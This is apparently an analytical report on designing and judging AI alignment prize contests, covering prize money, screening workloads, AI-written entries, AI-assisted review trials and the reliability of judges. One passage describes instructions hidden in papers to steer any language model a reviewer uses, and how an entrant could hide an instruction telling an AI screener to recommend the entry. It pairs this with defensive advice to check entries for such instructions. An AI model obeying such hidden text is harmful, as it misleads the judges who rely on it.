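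They also suit a first stage meant to collect ideas. Rosa (2018), in *Solving the AI Race finalists*, awarded $15,000 to six of the 59 entries in a contest on avoiding a dangerous race to build AI. He wanted the most diverse pool of ideas possible and planned to test the solutions' robustness later. A prize at that stage means only that an idea is worth examining further.

Readers may take a prize to mean more than it does. Linh Chi Nguyen and Bradford Saad, two of the AI Impacts judges, both urged people to read Thane Ruthenis's essay critically because it was receiving a top prize. David Manley, another judge, advised anyone who read Laine's winning essays to also read Oscar Delaney's "Tentatively against making AIs 'wise'" as a counterbalance. Someone who chose what to read by prize size would have started with Laine and might never have reached Delaney's essay, which won $500.

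Schukraft similarly worried that Open Philanthropy's much larger prizes might lead other researchers to treat the winners' subjects as the best ones to explore.

A small award needs at least a sentence of explanation, because readers can't tell from the amount whether the judges found the conclusion sound or wrong but interesting. Maria Avramidou won $500 from AI Impacts for an essay on how AI values might evolve. Nguyen commented that the essay drew attention to a neglected problem but didn't convince her that its evolutionary arguments applied to AI. AI Alignment Awards published only the names of its honourable mentions, so readers couldn't tell whether the judges liked the proposals or saw promise in the people.

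### Why the AI Alignment Prize shrank

The AI Alignment Prize ran for four rounds with the same organisers and funder, and entries fell from over 40 to 10. Mowshowitz and Slepnev initially offered $5,000, but the prize was so popular that they paid $15,000 in the first round. They paid $15,000, $10,000 and $20,000 in the next three rounds. The wiki page *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize* gives the total as $50,000, but its figures for the rounds add up to $60,000.

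Participation may have fallen less steeply than it appears. The organisers counted 37 entries in the second round but 12 participants in the third, and some people had submitted several entries each. The fourth round allowed one entry per person, so its total of 10 can be compared with the third round's 12, but the earlier counts may not be comparable with either.

A lack of money cannot explain the pattern by itself, because the average payout rose from less than $375 per entry in the first round to $2,000 in the last. One reader argued that the number of entries should stabilise because fewer rivals mean a better chance of winning. But entrants had to decide whether to take part before they knew how many rivals they had or how far the organisers would raise the pool.

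After the third round, Mowshowitz and Slepnev suspected that two and a half months had been too short. They gave people five and a half months for the next round and received two fewer entries, which suggests that time wasn't the main obstacle.

In the comments on the final results from Mowshowitz and colleagues, one organiser gave a different explanation. He said novelty had attracted people to the first rounds, but the prize offered too little money and prestige to keep them. He thought few people would work for a chance at $5,000, and that ten times the money would mostly attract bad entries. Prestige might have helped, but it would fall with the number of entries. He had suggested closing the prize because he didn't enjoy running a project that wasn't growing, and he had no good ideas for changing that.

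Entrants and readers gave their own reasons. One had felt discouraged in the second round because the winning work looked more polished than anything he could realistically produce. Another, whose job was running the LessWrong website, thought a winning entry would take him about a month. A third had stopped paying attention because the money seemed to go to established people for work they would have done anyway.

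That last complaint had come up earlier, when Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter won the second round with a 67-page paper that was already in progress. In the comments on Mowshowitz and colleagues' announcement of the results, the funder, Paul Christiano, replied that he wanted good alignment work to be consistently well paid. Excluding work that would have happened anyway would save him some money, but it would push every winner to claim that the prize had made the difference. This is a strong argument against a rule that nobody could enforce, but it doesn't help organisers whose main aim is to attract new people.

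The prize did cause some work to appear. In the comments on the first-round results from Mowshowitz and colleagues, Scott Garrabrant said that his winning post had sat 20% finished in his drafts for months, and that completing it had started him writing publicly. Vanessa Kosoy thought she would probably not have written her winning research agenda without the prize, or would have written it much later. Both already worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an alignment research group, so the prize got two professionals to publish.

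Alexander Turner is the best example of a non-professional who won. As a student, he spent perhaps five to ten hours a week of his spare time on his third-round entry, which won $2,500. In the next round he shared first place and won $7,500.

These explanations come from the few people who commented, and one of them suggested surveying the applicants to learn whether his experience was typical. The discussion still persuaded the organiser that a competition was the wrong way to bring people into the field. He wrote that beginners "need gradual rewards, not one-shot high stakes", and thought a flat subsidy for studying and mentoring might work better. Another reader proposed a conventional, prestigious prize and a separate one that would run continuously, pay as soon as an entry met a subjective threshold, and subtract any salary or grant the author had already received for the work.

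### Paying for work that already exists

Some winners of a retroactive prize would have done the work anyway, but the judges can wait until a piece is finished and readers have had time to find mistakes. *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* (2026) describes a prize of this kind, with $40,000 set aside for September and at least $60,000 for December, for research on corrigibility done that year. Researchers don't apply. Instead, the fund's manager watches forums and paper archives and asks people to send suggestions.

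This saves researchers from writing an entry, but it favours work the manager is likely to come across. It can change what people work on only if they know about the money in advance. Open Philanthropy's $75,000 award to the Forecasting Research Institute for its persuasion tournament served only as recognition, since nobody at the Institute could have planned for it.

Retroactive judges have time to ask who contributed to an idea. David Dalrymple won $5,000 from the Alignment Research Center for a proposal he had made before the ELK contest opened. In a comment on the first-round results, he said he thought he would have been half as likely to have the idea without an earlier comment by Scott Viteri. He used the Shapley value, which averages what each contributor adds over every order in which the contributors could have arrived. Viteri adds nothing if he comes first, because his comment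 alone doesn't produce the idea, and 50% if he comes second, because Dalrymple would have been half as likely to have the idea without him. The average is 25%, so Dalrymple suggested giving Viteri a quarter of the prize, and he believed the Center did so.

### One prize or several?

Economists who study contests usually ask how to divide a fixed sum so that contestants work as hard as possible. Moldovanu and Sela (2001) gave a well-known answer in *The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests*. In their model, contestants know their own ability but not their rivals', no one recovers their effort whether they win or lose, and the best performance takes first prize. Contestants care only about their average gain, not about risk.

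If each additional hour is no harder for a contestant to put in than the last, the organiser should put all the money into first prize. A second prize encourages people of middling ability, but it also makes coming second less of a loss for the ablest, who do most of the work. If each additional hour is harder than the last, several prizes can be better, because it is harder to get the ablest contestants to do more. Additional hours probably do get harder for people like Turner, who have to fit an entry around their studies.

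The advantage of a single prize can shrink when the best performance doesn't always win. In a simpler model, named after the economist Gordon Tullock, each contestant's chance of winning equals their share of everyone's total effort. If *n* identical contestants compete for one prize *V*, each puts in effort worth *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*². With ten contestants and $10,000, that is $900 each. Suppose the organiser instead offers two prizes of $5,000 and chooses the second winner in the same way from the remaining nine. Each contestant then puts in about $844 worth of effort, $450 for the first prize and $394 for the second. The single prize produces only about 7% more effort, while splitting it doubles each contestant's chance of winning something.

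Several assumptions of the Moldovanu and Sela model fail in conceptual contests, where people have to judge quality because they cannot measure it. The best entry may not win, and there may be no single best entry if one offers a diagnosis and another a method. Entrants also cannot estimate their chances well when they don't know which the judges prefer. Raising the first prize may then lead them to spend more time guessing what the judges like, which isn't the kind of effort the organiser wants.

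Other assumptions in the model can fail even in a contest with perfect measurement. The model fixes the number of contestants, but the AI Alignment Prize lost most of its entrants. Entrants work for recognition and feedback as well as money. Total effort is also often the wrong aim, since an organiser hoping for a breakthrough cares about the best entry, and one looking for researchers cares about who takes part.

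The theory still gives a good reason to make some awards larger than others. If every successful entry earns $5,000, an entrant who is sure of passing has no financial reason to improve the work further. An organiser with $100,000 could offer $5,000 to each of up to 12 entries that meet a published standard, and reserve $40,000 for one that meets a stricter standard, also published in advance. If nobody wins the $40,000, it could fund the next round, which would give people who need more than a few months a reason to keep working.

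## Planning and limiting the judges' work

Organisers choose the prize money before a contest opens, but the time judging takes depends on how many people enter. The Alignment Research Center was surprised to receive 197 ELK proposals. If its two people had each spent half an hour on every proposal, the first reading would have taken 197 hours in total. Organisers can estimate this work in advance and decide what to cut if too many entries arrive.

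### How many hours to plan for

Most of the work consists of screening entries, reading finalists and meeting to decide:

judging hours = (entries × screeners × minutes per entry ÷ 60) + (finalists × judges × hours per finalist) + (judges × hours of meetings)

Suppose a contest receives 120 entries, close to the 118 that AI Alignment Awards received and the 135 that Schukraft reported. If two screeners each spend ten minutes on every entry, they need 40 hours in total. If four senior judges then each spend an hour on each of 24 finalists, they need 96 hours. Two two-hour meetings of the four judges add 16 hours, for a total of 152. If the four judges instead each spend an hour on all 120 entries, they need 480 hours before they meet.

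Screening makes the most difference for the senior judges, who are the hardest to replace. It cuts each one's reading from 120 hours, or three full working weeks, to 24 hours. A late entry adds 20 minutes of screening, but a late addition to the finalists adds four hours of work, as much as screening 12 entries.

The formula leaves out the time judges spend writing comments. AI Impacts published comments on all 14 winning entries. If four judges each spend half an hour writing about each of 14 winners, they need another 28 hours in total. Bradford Saad, one of the AI Impacts judges, apologised for commenting on only some of the winners in time. The organisers also gave the winners the judges' feedback and let them revise their essays before the announcement, which improved some of the published work but added a step to the schedule.

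Lack of time also led the Alignment Research Center to leave its mistakes uncorrected, and AI Impacts lost its fifth judge, Wei Dai, because of timing. The organisers of Cluelessness Critiques had trouble recruiting judges. When a reader questioned the choice of judges, one organiser replied in the comments on *Announcing Cluelessness Critiques Competition* that he had tried to recruit other experts, but "it didn't come together". He needed people with good judgement, relevant expertise and, crucially, the willingness to put in the time.

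That contest left little time for judging. According to PhilEvents' *Cluelessness Critiques Competition*, entries of roughly 200 to 5,000 words were due on 14 August 2026, and the organisers planned to announce the winners in the week of 24 August. At 250 words a minute, reading 76 essays of the maximum length once would take about 25 hours. Organisers can make such a commitment easier to accept by paying judges and telling them the expected hours before they agree. At $100 an hour, the 152-hour plan would cost $15,200, which is a lot compared with the $25,000 that AI Impacts paid in prizes, but unpaid judges would still have to give up the same number of hours.

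### Good entries lost in screening

Screening saves senior judges' time, but they never see the good entries that screeners reject. Suppose two screeners each recognise a deserving entry 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. If both must pass an entry, 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of deserving entries reach the senior judges. If either can pass it, 96% do, because both screeners miss only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%.

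The generous rule also lets through more weak entries. Suppose 12 of the 120 entries deserve to reach the final, and each screener mistakenly passes 20% of the other 108. The table compares the two rules with a compromise in which a third screener decides when the first two disagree. The hours cover screening and the four senior judges' reading, but not meetings.

| Rule | Deserving entries kept, out of 12 | Other entries passed, out of 108 | Finalists | Hours |
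|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both screeners must pass it | 7.7 | 4.3 | 12 | 88 |
| A third screener settles disagreements | 10.8 | 11.2 | 22 | 134 |
| Either screener can pass it | 11.5 | 38.9 | 50 | 242 |

Compared with the strict rule, using a third screener saves about three deserving entries and takes 15 extra hours for each. The generous rule saves nearly four and takes 40 extra hours for each. The third screener is the better use of time unless the organiser is looking for one exceptional entry and would greatly regret missing it.

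These figures depend on the screeners making different mistakes. Two students from the same research group may both overlook an entry that uses unfamiliar vocabulary. If two screeners always make the same mistakes, all three rules keep 80% of the deserving entries, and the second screener adds nothing. Organisers should therefore choose screeners with different backgrounds.

They can also ask a senior judge to read ten randomly chosen rejected entries. Finding a good one would be a serious warning, but finding none would not be very reassuring, because a sample of ten can easily miss them. Under the strict rule in the example, about 4% of rejected entries deserved better, so the sample has only about a one-in-three chance of including one.

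Open Philanthropy reduced the risk by screening only for good faith, but its judges then had to choose the finalists from all the remaining essays. If two judges had each spent 15 minutes on each of 130 essays, choosing the finalists would have taken them a combined 65 hours.

Organisers can also share the work with entrants, as FQxI, an institute that supports research on foundational questions in physics, did in its 2025 essay contest. FQxI (2025) promised that at least two expert readers would score every eligible essay from 1 to 10. Entrants could become finalists only if they had also rated three essays that FQxI assigned to them. With 120 entrants, this would add three ratings per essay without using any of the judges' time. However, entrants can gain by giving rivals low scores, so an organiser should not eliminate anyone on these ratings alone. FQxI also gave its final judges more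 than five weeks, from 2 December to 9 January.

### Limits on length

Contests have set very different limits on what judges must read. The reading times below assume 250 words a minute and 500 words a page.

| Contest | Limit | Time for one reading |
|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Awards | 500 words, plus supplementary material | 2 minutes for the main text |
| Cluelessness Critiques | Roughly 200 to 5,000 words | 1 to 20 minutes |
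| Open Philanthropy worldviews contest | None, but a warning that essays over 5,000 words would be harder to engage with | 20 minutes at 5,000 words |
| Future of Life Foundation competition | About ten pages that judges read from start to finish | 20 minutes |
| AI Impacts essay competition | None | Depends on the entry |

A 500-word limit can make screening unnecessary. Four senior judges could each spend ten minutes on every one of 120 such entries in a total of 80 hours, less than the 136 hours of reading in the original example. The student screening that AI Alignment Awards planned would therefore have saved fairly little time while introducing screening errors.

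Five hundred words are enough to state an idea but rarely enough to defend it. Everitt and Hutter needed 67 pages for their winning paper in the AI Alignment Prize. AI Alignment Awards accepted supplementary material for this reason, so the short text worked more like an application. In the AI Impacts competition, Cotton-Barratt accepted work of any length, but entrants were asked for a summary of 100 to 200 words on the entry form. Screeners could use such a summary to decide who should read an entry, but not to judge whether its argument is sound.

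The Future of Life Foundation limited the demands on judges' attention rather than the size of an entry. *Judging Criteria* allowed entrants to add about 20 pages of supporting material, unlimited appendices and any amount of code, but required them to tell the judges what to look at first. For code, this meant either a readable outline of no more than two pages or a demonstration that someone could get running on a new computer in about five minutes. This makes large projects manageable, but it lets entrants steer judges away from weak parts. Judges should therefore choose at least one further passage themselves. The Foundation likewise expected its judges to inspect areas of their own choosing.

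Open Philanthropy's warning is harder to follow than a firm limit. An entrant with an 8,000-word argument doesn't know whether cutting 3,000 words will help more than the missing detail will hurt. If judges plan to stop reading at some point, the organizers should state that point in the rules.

Organisers can also look at ideas before entrants write them up. The Alignment Research Center offered short replies to rough outlines of ELK proposals, but only if it had time, and warned that it might have to stop if too many entries arrived. Sourbut and Jacobson let entrants send a plan or a brief version by 21 June 2026, four weeks before the final deadline, to learn whether they seemed on track for a prize.

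If a reply takes ten minutes and screening a full entry takes 20, replying to outlines saves time only if more than half of the people who ask decide not to enter. Entrants benefit more, because they may avoid spending weeks on an idea that can't win. A fixed date for outlines lets the organiser set aside hours to reply.

### Entries written by AI

AI makes the number of entries harder to predict, because one person can now produce a dozen essays in an afternoon. In 2024, AI Impacts found that only one of its 90 entries was obviously written by a language model alone. Two years later, one of the Cluelessness Critiques organisers wrote in *Selected Cluelessness Critique Competition Entries* that he would not publish some of the less readable pieces, and attributed their poor readability to AI generation.

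In Open Philanthropy's *Rules & FAQs* for an earlier contest, a good-faith entry could not be AI-generated and was expected to be at least 3,000 words long. Length used to be some evidence of effort, but now that a model can write a long essay in minutes, a minimum length mostly gives judges more to read.

A ban on AI writing is also hard to enforce. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of five AI-text detectors on 50,156 reviews of research papers. The detectors often misclassified reviews that people had written and then polished with a language model. An organiser who relied on such detectors to reject entries would exclude people who had used AI only to improve their English.

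A safer approach is to limit the number of entries per person and screen out off-topic, incoherent or unsupported text, whether a person or an AI wrote it. How much more to ask of entrants depends on the organiser's aim. A funder who only wants good arguments can accept one from an AI. An organiser looking for researchers needs to know what entrants understand, and could ask each finalist to explain their argument in a 15-minute call. With 24 finalists, the calls would take one judge six hours.

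The AI Philosophy Competition, which closed to entries on 31 October 2026, went furthest in accepting AI. It required essays to be primarily AI-generated, though people could give some guidance. Zachary Goodsell and Elliott Thornley organised it to find out how good AI is at philosophy. Each entrant could submit up to three essays and had to report how they produced each one. The judges, who include the philosophers David Chalmers and Hilary Greaves, can award $6,000 for the best essays and another $5,000 for creative methods. Rewarding methods separately makes sense because a good method could help other people produce more good essays, whereas a single good essay could come from a lucky prompt. But the reports add to the judges' reading.

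### What trials of AI reviewers found

Judges can also use AI. The Future of Life Foundation let its judges triage entries with AI and invited entrants to include AI-generated digests of long material. The best evidence on this kind of help comes from research conferences, where organisers have tested it on thousands of papers.

*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025) describes a randomised trial at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference with 11,603 submissions. About an hour after a reviewer submitted a review, an AI system sent suggestions, which only the reviewer and the conference chairs could see. The reviewer could ignore them. The system commented on more than 20,000 reviews. According to Kim and colleagues, 27% of the reviewers who received suggestions revised their reviews, which became longer and, in a blind evaluation, more informative. A contest could use AI in the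 same way to point out vague comments before judges send them to entrants.

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that wrote a full review of each of 22,977 papers at AAAI-26, another large AI conference. The AI reviews were clearly labelled, gave no scores and were added to the human reviews without replacing any human reviewers. The system examined each paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in separate steps, then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. The whole run took less than a day and cost less than $1 per paper.

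In 5,834 survey responses, authors and conference reviewers rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine measures. The largest advantage was in finding technical errors, at 0.67 points on a scale from −2 to 2. But the AI reviews focused more on minor issues and contained more technical errors of their own. The most common complaint in the written comments was that the AI judged novelty, significance and impact poorly. The survey was voluntary, so the ratings may not represent everyone at the conference.

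Biswas and colleagues also planted 783 flaws in published papers and counted how many appeared in the system's final reviews. The reviews included 76% of the flaws in correctness but only 45% of those in significance. A single prompt to the same kind of model found 61% and 26%. The step devoted to significance had found 53% of the significance flaws, but the system dropped some of them when it compiled the final review. A judge who reads only an AI's summary could therefore miss a problem that the AI had found.

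These results are a warning for conceptual contests, where judges often need to assess significance above all. The conference ran its reviews in late 2025, and newer models may do better. Human reviewers can also be unreliable. In an earlier experiment that Kim and colleagues cite, only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw the experimenters had inserted.

Kim and colleagues ran a different kind of trial at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference with 24,661 submissions. They took papers whose authors allowed reviewers some AI help and randomly moved 1,686 of them to a policy that banned it. Under the permissive policy, reviewers could use AI to understand a paper and polish their own writing, but not to assess the paper. The ban made almost no difference to acceptance rates (27.0%, compared with 26.5% under the permissive policy) or average scores (3.31 out of 6, compared with 3.32).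 Reviews under the permissive policy were about 7% longer.

Many reviewers broke the rules, so the trial measured the effect of the policies rather than of AI itself. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban said they had used a language model, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy reported at least one forbidden use. The trial excluded the 743 position papers, which argue for a view instead of presenting technical results and so are the closest to entries in a conceptual contest. None of their reviewers were allowed to use AI.

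The ICML organisers caught some violations with instructions hidden in the papers. These directed any language model that a reviewer used to read the paper to include two particular phrases in its answer. An entrant could use the same trick against a panel by hiding an instruction to recommend the entry. Before triaging entries with AI, organisers should extract each entry's text and check it for hidden instructions.

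For now, AI is more useful for rescuing entries than for rejecting them. An organiser could run a model on everything the screeners rejected and have another person look at the entries it recommends. This takes little effort, and a bad recommendation wastes only a few minutes. An AI could also replace one of two screeners under the rule that either can pass an entry, saving 20 hours in the example. If the AI recognised 80% of deserving entries independently of the human screener, the contest would still keep 96% of them. However, none of these trials shows that AI can do this for philosophical or alignment proposals.

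### What a proof checker leaves open

If an entry includes a formally written proof, a proof assistant such as Lean can check definitively whether every step follows from the stated definitions and assumptions. If Maximilian Snyder had submitted his impossibility result as a formal proof, the judges could have relied on the software to check the logic, but they would still have had to decide whether his two rules describe agents that anyone would want to build.

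A valid proof can also fail to address the problem it was meant to solve. For example, an entrant might assume that an agent cannot influence its shutdown button, then prove that the agent will never stop people from pressing it. The assumption removes the behaviour that makes the shutdown problem hard. Assumptions may also contradict each other. Any conclusion follows from a contradiction, so a proof assistant would accept both a proof that an agent is perfectly safe and a proof that it is not.

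Organisers can guard against contradictory assumptions by asking for an example of an agent that satisfies all of them at once. Software can check the example too, but it can't establish that a real AI system would resemble that agent. Judges also have to compare the formal theorem with the entrant's English description, which may overstate what the theorem proves.

Commenting on AI Alignment Awards' contest announcement, Koen Holtman noted that some proofs of corrigibility cover only part of an agent's lifetime. One paper on his reading list, *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, also discusses how a proof about a model relates to claims about a real system's safety.

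An organiser who expects formal proofs could ask for a one-page list of the definitions and assumptions, with a sentence on why a real AI system might satisfy each one. After the software has checked the proof, judges can spend most of their hour on that page.

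## Measuring and improving agreement between judges

Organisers have published little that shows whether another panel would have chosen the same winners. The Alignment Research Center admitted to "slightly inconsistent standards", and Schukraft accepted that other judges could reasonably have picked other winners. Neither admission shows whether a second panel would have replaced one of Open Philanthropy's six winners or all six. Each judge's scores would give a rough answer, but no alignment contest appears to have published them.

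AI Impacts published signed comments from three judges on Rudolf Laine's winning essay, and two of them disagreed about its main claim. The essay persuaded Bradford Saad, who had nominated it for a top prize, that Laine's idea of amortised optimisation explains much of the difference between wisdom and intelligence. David Manley doubted that the idea separates wise judgements from unwise ones, and thought that careful reasoning other people can follow mattered more. Linh Chi Nguyen supported a top prize but found the essay's parts so poorly connected that she had trouble remembering what it contained.

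Even these comments don't show how far apart the judges' scores were. Manley called the essay very thought-provoking and may have scored it highly despite his objections. Nguyen wrote that each of the top four entries deserved a top prize, so readers can't tell how she ranked them. A table of the scores each named judge gave each entry would have shown Manley's score and Nguyen's ranking.

### Two committees, the same papers

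Research conferences have measured agreement by having two groups of reviewers judge the same work. In 2014, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence chaired the programme of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process, or 26%. The chairs had predicted 25% and 20%.

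Other researchers were alarmed that each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Overall disagreement in the same results looks modest because both committees rejected 101 of the papers, and most submissions to a selective conference are fairly easy to reject.

The conference repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees disagreed about 23% of them, compared with an expected 35% if both had accepted papers at random at the same rate. It also calculates what would have happened if the conference had been more or less selective.

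| Papers counted as accepted | Acceptance rate | Accepted papers that the other committee would reject | Same figure for random choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those chosen for talks | 3.1% | 88.8% | 96.9% |
| All except the weakest accepted papers | 16.0% | 63.2% | 84.0% |
| Actual decisions | 22.7% | 50.6% | 77.3% |
| Actual decisions plus the best rejected papers | 34.4% | 42.7% | 65.6% |

The top row should worry contest organisers most, because Open Philanthropy and Cluelessness Critiques each gave prizes to about 4% of their essays. One NeurIPS committee chose 29 papers for talks and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. The comparison with essay prizes isn't exact, since the people choosing talks also considered which papers would interest a broad audience.

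Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the senior reviewers about the papers on which the committees had disagreed. In 48% of the responses, they said the paper was borderline and there had been no real disagreement. In another 45% they stood by their own committee, and in 7% they thought the other committee was right. Some of the real disagreements were about how much a contribution was worth. In others, one committee had noticed an incorrect proof or similar earlier work that the other had missed.

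A unanimous panel is also only weak evidence that another panel would reach the same decision. For 24 of the papers, each committee was unanimous, but the two committees reached opposite decisions.

### The reliability of one judge and of several

Inter-rater reliability is the degree to which different judges give the same entries similar scores. Researchers often measure it with the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the entries. A value of 1 means all judges give each entry the same score, and a value of 0 means one judge's score doesn't help predict another's. By convention, 0.75 counts as good.

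Cortes and Lawrence used a simple model to show where the rest of the variation comes from. They treated each score as the sum of three parts:

- the quality that all reviewers see in the paper
- the reviewer's general harshness or leniency
- the reviewer's personal opinion of that particular paper

In the 2014 data, the variances of these parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. If an organiser corrects for harshness, the reliability of a single score is 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27), or about 0.5. About half of the remaining variation is therefore opinion that other reviewers don't share.

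Averaging several scores helps because the judges' personal opinions partly cancel out. If *r* is the reliability of one judge, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of *k* judges:

reliability of the average = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

With *r* = 0.3, four judges have a reliability of 1.2 / 1.9, or about 0.63, and ten have a reliability of 3 / 3.7, or about 0.81.

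| Reliability of one judge | Four judges | Ten judges | Judges needed for 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.53 | 27 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 12 |
| 0.3 | 0.63 | 0.81 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 3 |

A reliability of 0.63 means if two panels of four similar judges scored the same entries, their average scores would correlate at about 0.63. Suppose one entry is better than another by one standard deviation of quality, where quality means the average score from a very large number of such judges. If the judges' errors follow a normal distribution and *r* is 0.3, one judge ranks the two entries correctly 68% of the time, four judges 82% and ten judges 93%.

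The extra accuracy takes a lot of reading time. If each of 24 finalists takes an hour to read, going from four judges to ten adds 144 hours. An organiser could instead ask the six extra judges to read only the eight entries closest to the cut-off, which adds 48 hours and helps with the decisions most likely to be wrong.

The NeurIPS results suggest that 0.3 is a realistic reliability for one reviewer. The two committees' average scores for the same papers correlated at 0.55 in 2014 and 0.59 in 2021. If each committee had three reviewers per paper, the formula implies a reliability of 0.29 for a single reviewer in 2014 and 0.32 in 2021. Both are well below the 0.5 from Cortes and Lawrence's model. One possible reason is that reviewers who discussed a paper moved towards each other's scores, so they looked more reliable than they were.

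### What grant reviewers add

Grant reviewers judge work that nobody has done yet, so they are a closer comparison for conceptual contests. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) covers 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. The reliability of a single review ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 across funders. The funders would have needed 8 to 14 reviewers per application to reach a reliability of 0.75.

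In *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*, Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019) found even less agreement. They analysed an experiment in which 412 scientists reviewed 48 grant proposals to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The average of three reviewers' overall scores had a reliability of only 0.2, and reaching 0.5 would have taken 12 reviewers. Reaching 0.5 for a proposal's significance, which judges of a conceptual contest often care about most, would have taken at least 17.

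Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) report the most pessimistic result in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*. They recreated the NIH's review process with 43 reviewers and 25 applications and found no agreement about the applications' quality. The outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed an application than on the research it proposed. In *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, Hamilton (2018) quotes one of the researchers as saying that each reviewer was consistent, but different reviewers gave different scores for the same number of weaknesses.

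All 25 applications were good enough to win funding eventually, so the reviewers had little difference in quality to detect, and this result doesn't prove that reviewers can't recognise quality. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee demonstrated the effect in *Local versus global inter-rater reliability for evaluating the internal validity*, using 72 applications to another American programme, each with three reviewers. Across all 72, the reliability of one reviewer was about 0.4. Among only the highest-scoring applications, the estimates were much lower and sometimes zero, although the reviewers and scores were the same. The proposals that Forscher and colleagues used had all won funding eventually too, so their figures may also be too low for a full pool of applicants.

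*The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise* reports the same pattern. Under a hypothetical funding cut-off, pairs of reviewers agreed on 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones. Reviewers with more expertise agreed no more often than those with less.

Low agreement among grant reviewers is common but not inevitable. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports very high agreement among the experts who assessed applications to a large European research programme. It is one of two exceptions in *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?*, a survey that otherwise cites reliabilities of around 0.2 for a single reviewer.

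### How far this applies to a small panel

Nobody appears to have repeated the NeurIPS experiment with an alignment contest, so organisers have to decide how far these figures apply to their own contests. Judges may well agree less in a conceptual contest. Conference reviewers share training and standards, and they can often check a proof or an experiment, whereas judges of an unfamiliar idea may disagree about what problem it should solve. In the Norwegian data, reviewers disagreed most in the humanities and least in mathematics and the natural sciences, although the gap was modest and nearly all the data for that comparison came from one funder.

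Other features of a contest should raise agreement. Open contests attract some very weak entries, which judges can reject without much dispute. The same few judges can also read every finalist, so one harsh judge lowers all the scores without changing the ranking. At NeurIPS, different papers had different reviewers, and some authors got more lenient ones than others.

The likely result is that a small panel will agree about which entries to reject and much less about which finalist should come first. AI Impacts had roughly this experience, since its judges agreed more about the top four than about their order. A single-judge reliability of 0.2 to 0.4 seems a reasonable assumption for planning, but an organiser can get a better figure from the contest itself:

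1. Each judge scores every finalist alone.
2. For each pair of judges, the organiser calculates the correlation between their scores, then averages the correlations of all the pairs to estimate *r*.
3. The organiser puts *r* into the Spearman-Brown formula to estimate the reliability of the panel's average.

This takes a few minutes with a spreadsheet, but the answer will be rough. With 24 finalists, the correlation for one pair of judges could easily be wrong by 0.2. It will also be lower than the correlation across all the entries, for the reason Erosheva and colleagues gave. Organisers should therefore publish it with a note that it covers only the finalists.

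### Why agreement is not correctness

Judges can agree perfectly and still be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence imagine two committees that choose papers by counting references, which would make their decisions consistent but worthless. In a less extreme case, Forscher and colleagues found that reviewers agreed more about the quality of the investigator than about anything else, possibly because publications and past grants are easy to count. A contest could probably raise agreement in the same way, by letting judges see which entrants are famous.

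Like-minded judges also agree easily because they share mistakes. The Spearman-Brown formula can't detect this, since it counts everything the judges have in common as quality. The invented figures below compare a like-minded panel with a mixed one. In both, 15% of the variation in one judge's scores reflects real merit. The like-minded judges also share a prejudice, such as a liking for a certain style of argument, that accounts for another 15%. In the mixed panel, each judge has a different prejudice of the same size.

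| Panel | Reliability with four judges | Correlation with merit | Reliability with ten judges | Correlation with merit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| Mixed | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.80 |

The like-minded panel is more reliable at either size, but the mixed panel is better at identifying merit, so an organiser who chose judges for their agreement would pick the worse panel. Adding judges with the same prejudice can never raise the correlation between the panel's scores and merit above 0.71, because averaging their scores doesn't cancel the prejudice out.

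Real organisers can't calculate the correlation with merit because they have no ground truth. They can still check whether judges from different backgrounds support the same entry, which is stronger evidence than support from four colleagues. Cortes and Lawrence add that some inconsistency can be useful in a process that will make errors anyway, because it keeps one kind of work from losing every time. A researcher with an unusual approach to alignment is better off with several contests judged by different panels than with one panel that always decides the same way.

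### Practice entries and harsh judges

Before judging starts, organisers can ask the whole panel to score the same few entries and compare their reasons. There is little evidence that this kind of training makes reviewers agree. Hesselberg and colleagues cite a systematic review that found only ten controlled trials of training for grant and journal reviewers, and no clear evidence that any method worked.

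Practice is still worth a few hours because it can expose different readings of the rubric. If judges had used the old AI Alignment Awards rules, for example, practising on an impossibility proof would have shown whether they agreed about what counts as advancing the science of alignment. The organisers could then have settled the question before it affected anyone's prize. But practice wouldn't, and shouldn't, have made Saad and Manley agree about wisdom.

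The practice entries can come from an earlier contest. At an hour per entry, three entries would take a panel of four judges a combined 12 hours. The judges should score the entries separately and write down a reason for each score. Without the reasons, the organiser will learn that the judges disagree but not whether the cause is the wording of a criterion, a missed step in the argument or a real difference of opinion.

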